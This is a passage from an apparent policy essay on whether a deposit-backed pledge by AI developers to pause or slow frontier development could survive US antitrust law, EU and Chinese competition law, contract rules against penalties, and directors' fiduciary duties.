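An assurance contract might create some legal risk even if it lapsed. Under the Justice Department's guidance for criminal cases, which Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offense, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it. Three developers that had signed and were waiting for a fourth could reply that they had not yet agreed to restrain anything, and nobody could easily show a loss. Still, signing would be slightly riskier than it is in the four-developer game, and a refund bonus would have to cover that risk.

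Courts also dislike private policing. In the 1930s, members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress manufacturers, refused to sell to stores that stocked copies of their designs. The guild sent shoppers to inspect the stores, audited its members' books, imposed heavy fines and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941, objecting that it had become "an extra-governmental agency". The Court added that the boycott would have been illegal even if state law had prohibited the copying.

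A pledge with evaluators, arbitrators and forfeited deposits looks uncomfortably similar to the guild's system. One difference is that the guild punished stores and copyists, while a pledge would punish only developers that had agreed to the penalty. The signatories would lose that advantage if they also tried to hurt developers that refused to join, for example by persuading chipmakers not to supply them.

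### Is safety a defense?

The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition endangered its customers.

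Developers make much the same argument for pacing, that competition makes them move too fast. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But unsafe bridges endanger strangers too, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

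Developers might do better to argue that some coordination is needed to produce the product. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play one another unless they agree on rules. This argument works well for shared safety tests, which help each company sell a more reliable product. It is weaker for a speed limit, because a developer can produce AI without one. Felstead notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement.

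### Four ways to coordinate a pause

The legal risk depends on how the developers coordinate. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. Its developer stops working on the model and tells the other developers, which stop working on similar models. The pause also covers releasing those models and publishing related research. Work resumes after the danger has been investigated, safeguards have been added, and the models meet a safety threshold.

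Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The table combines them with Felstead's assessment of the legal risk and adds where a deposit could fit.

| Version | Why developers pause | Risk under US antitrust law | Where a deposit could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after a failed test | Low, because there is no agreement | Behind one developer's own promise |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties and an arbitrator | High, because a court may find it illegal per se | As the penalty in the contract |
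| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend | In each developer's contract with the auditor |
| Required pausing | A law or regulation | None for obeying the law | As a bond that the regulator requires |

An assurance contract with deposits is a pausing agreement, the form of coordinated pausing with the greatest legal risk. Alaga and Schuett expected that developers could avoid antitrust problems by each contracting separately with a third party, but noted that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. An independent auditor using objective tests would make the arrangement easier to defend under the rule of reason.

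The toy makers' case supports Felstead's caution. If each contract took effect only once all the rivals had signed one, a court could easily treat them as a single agreement. Removing that condition would reduce the legal risk, but each developer would again have to hold back without knowing whether the others would.

Backing a voluntary promise with a deposit is much safer legally. Anthropic could put money in escrow and forfeit it to a charity if it broke its own 14-day rule, without any rival being a party. It would have to avoid wording the promise as an offer to its rivals. The deposit would give them better evidence that Anthropic meant to wait. In a stag hunt this might encourage them to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma Anthropic would only guarantee itself the payoff of −5.

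### Getting permission

The simplest form of permission is guidance from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal.

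In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. In its notice, the FTC asked which topics, technologies and business models need more guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded with a request for safe harbors, or protected categories, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. It emphasized sharing information and reducing risks, which is very different from a joint limit on the pace of AI development. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Most experts on the Chamber's November panel wanted guidance on AI safety but no exemption.

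New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but private plaintiffs could still argue for the per se rule. A business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan they have described, would not bind private plaintiffs either. In July 2020 the department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments. That plan was meant to increase output, so it was much easier to approve than a slowdown would be. A letter would still be worth requesting for a pledge, because the developers would learn which terms worried the government before depositing any money.

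Informal government approval would not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had supported prices by buying up surplus gasoline argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorized it. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore wouldn't protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a speed limit.

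The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defense, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defense against federal and state antitrust suits. An official must first find a possible direct threat to the national defense, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using the law to slow AI development would be unusual, because it exists mainly to increase production. It would also require the president to treat the AI race as a threat to national defense.

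A new statute could go further. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The law Amodei proposed in November would work similarly for pacing. It could also require deposits, like the clean-up bonds the government requires from oil companies.

Congress could instead leave the pledge voluntary and change how courts judge it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages plaintiffs can win, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. This amendment would suit a restraint pledge better than another of Felstead's suggestions,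 a law modeled on the 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

Congress has considered antitrust exemptions only for sharing information, which is an easier case than an agreement to stop work. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bipartisan bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. An exemption for sharing warnings would let developers tell one another about a dangerous capability, but it would not let them agree to stop work because of it.

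Developers can at least lobby for a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that antitrust law doesn't prohibit joint petitions to the government. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that even without a new law, developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and standards, but a binding limit on development speed is the hardest kind of cooperation to pursue through existing legal avenues.

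### The case against a broad exemption

The companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to companies protecting themselves from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Although he had voted to keep the old guidelines, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

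Their suspicion has a sound basis, because developers that may lawfully meet to discuss how fast to release models could easily go on to discuss prices, customers or researchers' pay. A joint slowdown also preserves the leader's position and gives every signatory longer to profit from its existing models. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts notes that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warns that Congress might write rules that technology soon makes obsolete, and that agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute.

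These are good reasons to refuse a broad exemption, but they apply much less to one that covers a single published contract with an end date. Such an exemption could require a government observer at every meeting, prohibit any discussion of prices or customers, and let any developer join on the same terms. It could also leave companies fully liable for anything outside the contract. Even Felstead, who wants the law to allow safety coordination, opposes a general exemption and favors a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

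### Europe and China

European Union law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Such agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales. But the article exempts agreements that improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in the market.

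The European Commission has allowed some agreements about technology and punished others. In 1999 it allowed makers of washing machines to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers would compare their pledge to the washing machine agreement, since both remove a harmful product, while opponents would compare it to the diesel agreement, since both hold back technology. The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top enforcer might prefer the diesel comparison.

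China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology. It allows exceptions for public purposes such as energy conservation and disaster relief, if consumers share the benefit and the agreement doesn't seriously restrict competition. In practice, the government's approval would matter more than the law's wording, because the government could order the country's developers to slow down.

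All three systems can apply to agreements made abroad that affect competition at home. American developers that sell their models in the EU would therefore need to comply with both EU and US competition law.

### Would a court let the deposit go?

Contract law poses another problem, because courts don't usually let private parties punish one another. Under Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a contract may fix the damages for a breach in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it. The section applies a similar limit to bonds, so replacing the deposit with a performance bond would not avoid the problem.

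A restraint deposit is sized to what a cheat would gain, but a court would look mainly at what its rivals would lose. In the earlier three-developer illustration, deterring a developer from taking a month's lead required a deposit of $51 billion if the cheat had a 50 percent chance of keeping the deposit. The lead was worth about $25 billion to the cheat, and since all three developers compete for one prize, the other two would together lose about the same amount. A court could treat the deposit as a penalty because it is about twice that loss.

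A modest pledge is easier to defend. Under the pledge that stretched development from 18 months to about 29, a company that cheated for a month gained $25 billion from its lead and $2.5 billion from earlier profits, but lost about $15 billion through the extra danger to its own business. Its net gain was about $12.5 billion, so a deposit of $25 billion would be enough to deter it at the same odds. Its rivals would each face the same danger, and their combined loss, including the prize, would be about $55 billion. A court could hardly call a deposit of less than half that loss excessive.

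Who receives the money also affects whether the deposit looks like a penalty. Sending forfeited deposits to a disaster-relief fund removes a rival's incentive to make false accusations, but a payment to an organization that has lost nothing doesn't look like compensation. To make it look more like compensation, the signatories might have to accept some risk of false accusations, for example by paying part of the money to those that kept their word.

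English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that courts should ask whether the sum owed for breaking a promise is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having it kept, rather than whether the sum is a fair estimate of the loss. Talal Makdessi had sold a large stake in an advertising business and broken his promise not to compete with it, and the court let the buyer withhold the remaining installments of the price. In a case it decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park. The operator had suffered no direct loss but had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free.

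The signatories to a restraint pledge have a strong interest in deterring secret racing, so they might choose English law for their contract. But a court could still order the money returned, even if a developer had handed it over in advance. In 1993 the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some other countries, ordered a bank in Jamaica to return a 25 percent deposit on a property sale because the deposit was unreasonably large.

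Developers could also design the payment as a reward. Each would pay into a fund and earn the money back month by month, as in Gersbach and colleagues' refunding club. In *Cavendish*, the judges applied the rule against penalties only to what a party must do after a breach, not to the conditions on which it earns a payment. But courts look at the substance of a contract as well as its wording, so they might still apply the rule if the arrangement were plainly a deposit under another name.

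None of these designs will help if the pledge itself breaks antitrust law. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer of onions refused to pay because the sale was part of a scheme to keep onions off the market. The Supreme Court made him pay, since he had received the onions at a fair price. But it explained that courts should not enforce conduct the Sherman Act prohibits. Making a developer forfeit its deposit for not holding back under such a pledge would enforce that conduct.

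A developer that cheated would therefore have a reason to argue that the pledge was illegal from the start. Facing competing claims, the escrow agent would probably hand the money to a court or wait for a ruling. If the developers thought there was a one in five chance that the court would return the deposit, the chance of losing it would fall from 50 to 40 percent. The deposit would then have to rise from $51 billion to about $64 billion. A developer that used this defense would invite lawsuits from customers, because it would be admitting that it had joined an illegal agreement. Arbitration would not avoid the problem, since a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy.

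### What directors owe shareholders

A developer's directors also have to justify the pledge to its owners. Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November 2026, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. A disinterested, informed director meets this duty if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the decision. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they need to own only $2 million of stock between them.

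OpenAI has the same legal form. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, whose directors are supposed to act for the shareholders' long-term benefit. Courts rarely overturn decisions that directors make carefully and in good faith. A board could reasonably conclude that a catastrophe would ruin shareholders too, and Anthropic had already warned investors of that danger in its prospectus.

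An assurance contract that needs every developer's signature is easier to defend than slowing down alone, because it binds a company only if its rivals are bound too. The deposit would need more explanation. A board would have to show that it had considered what else the company could do with $51 billion and how likely it was to lose the money by mistake. It would probably also have to tell investors about the deposit and the terms for forfeiting it.

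Delaware courts consider directors disloyal if they knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if they expect it to be profitable or think it is good for the world. If a company's lawyers advised that the pledge was illegal per se, its directors could not safely sign until Congress or the president had provided a legal defense. A business review letter might reassure them about federal enforcement, but they would still have to consider how a court would rule in the next lawsuit by subscribers.
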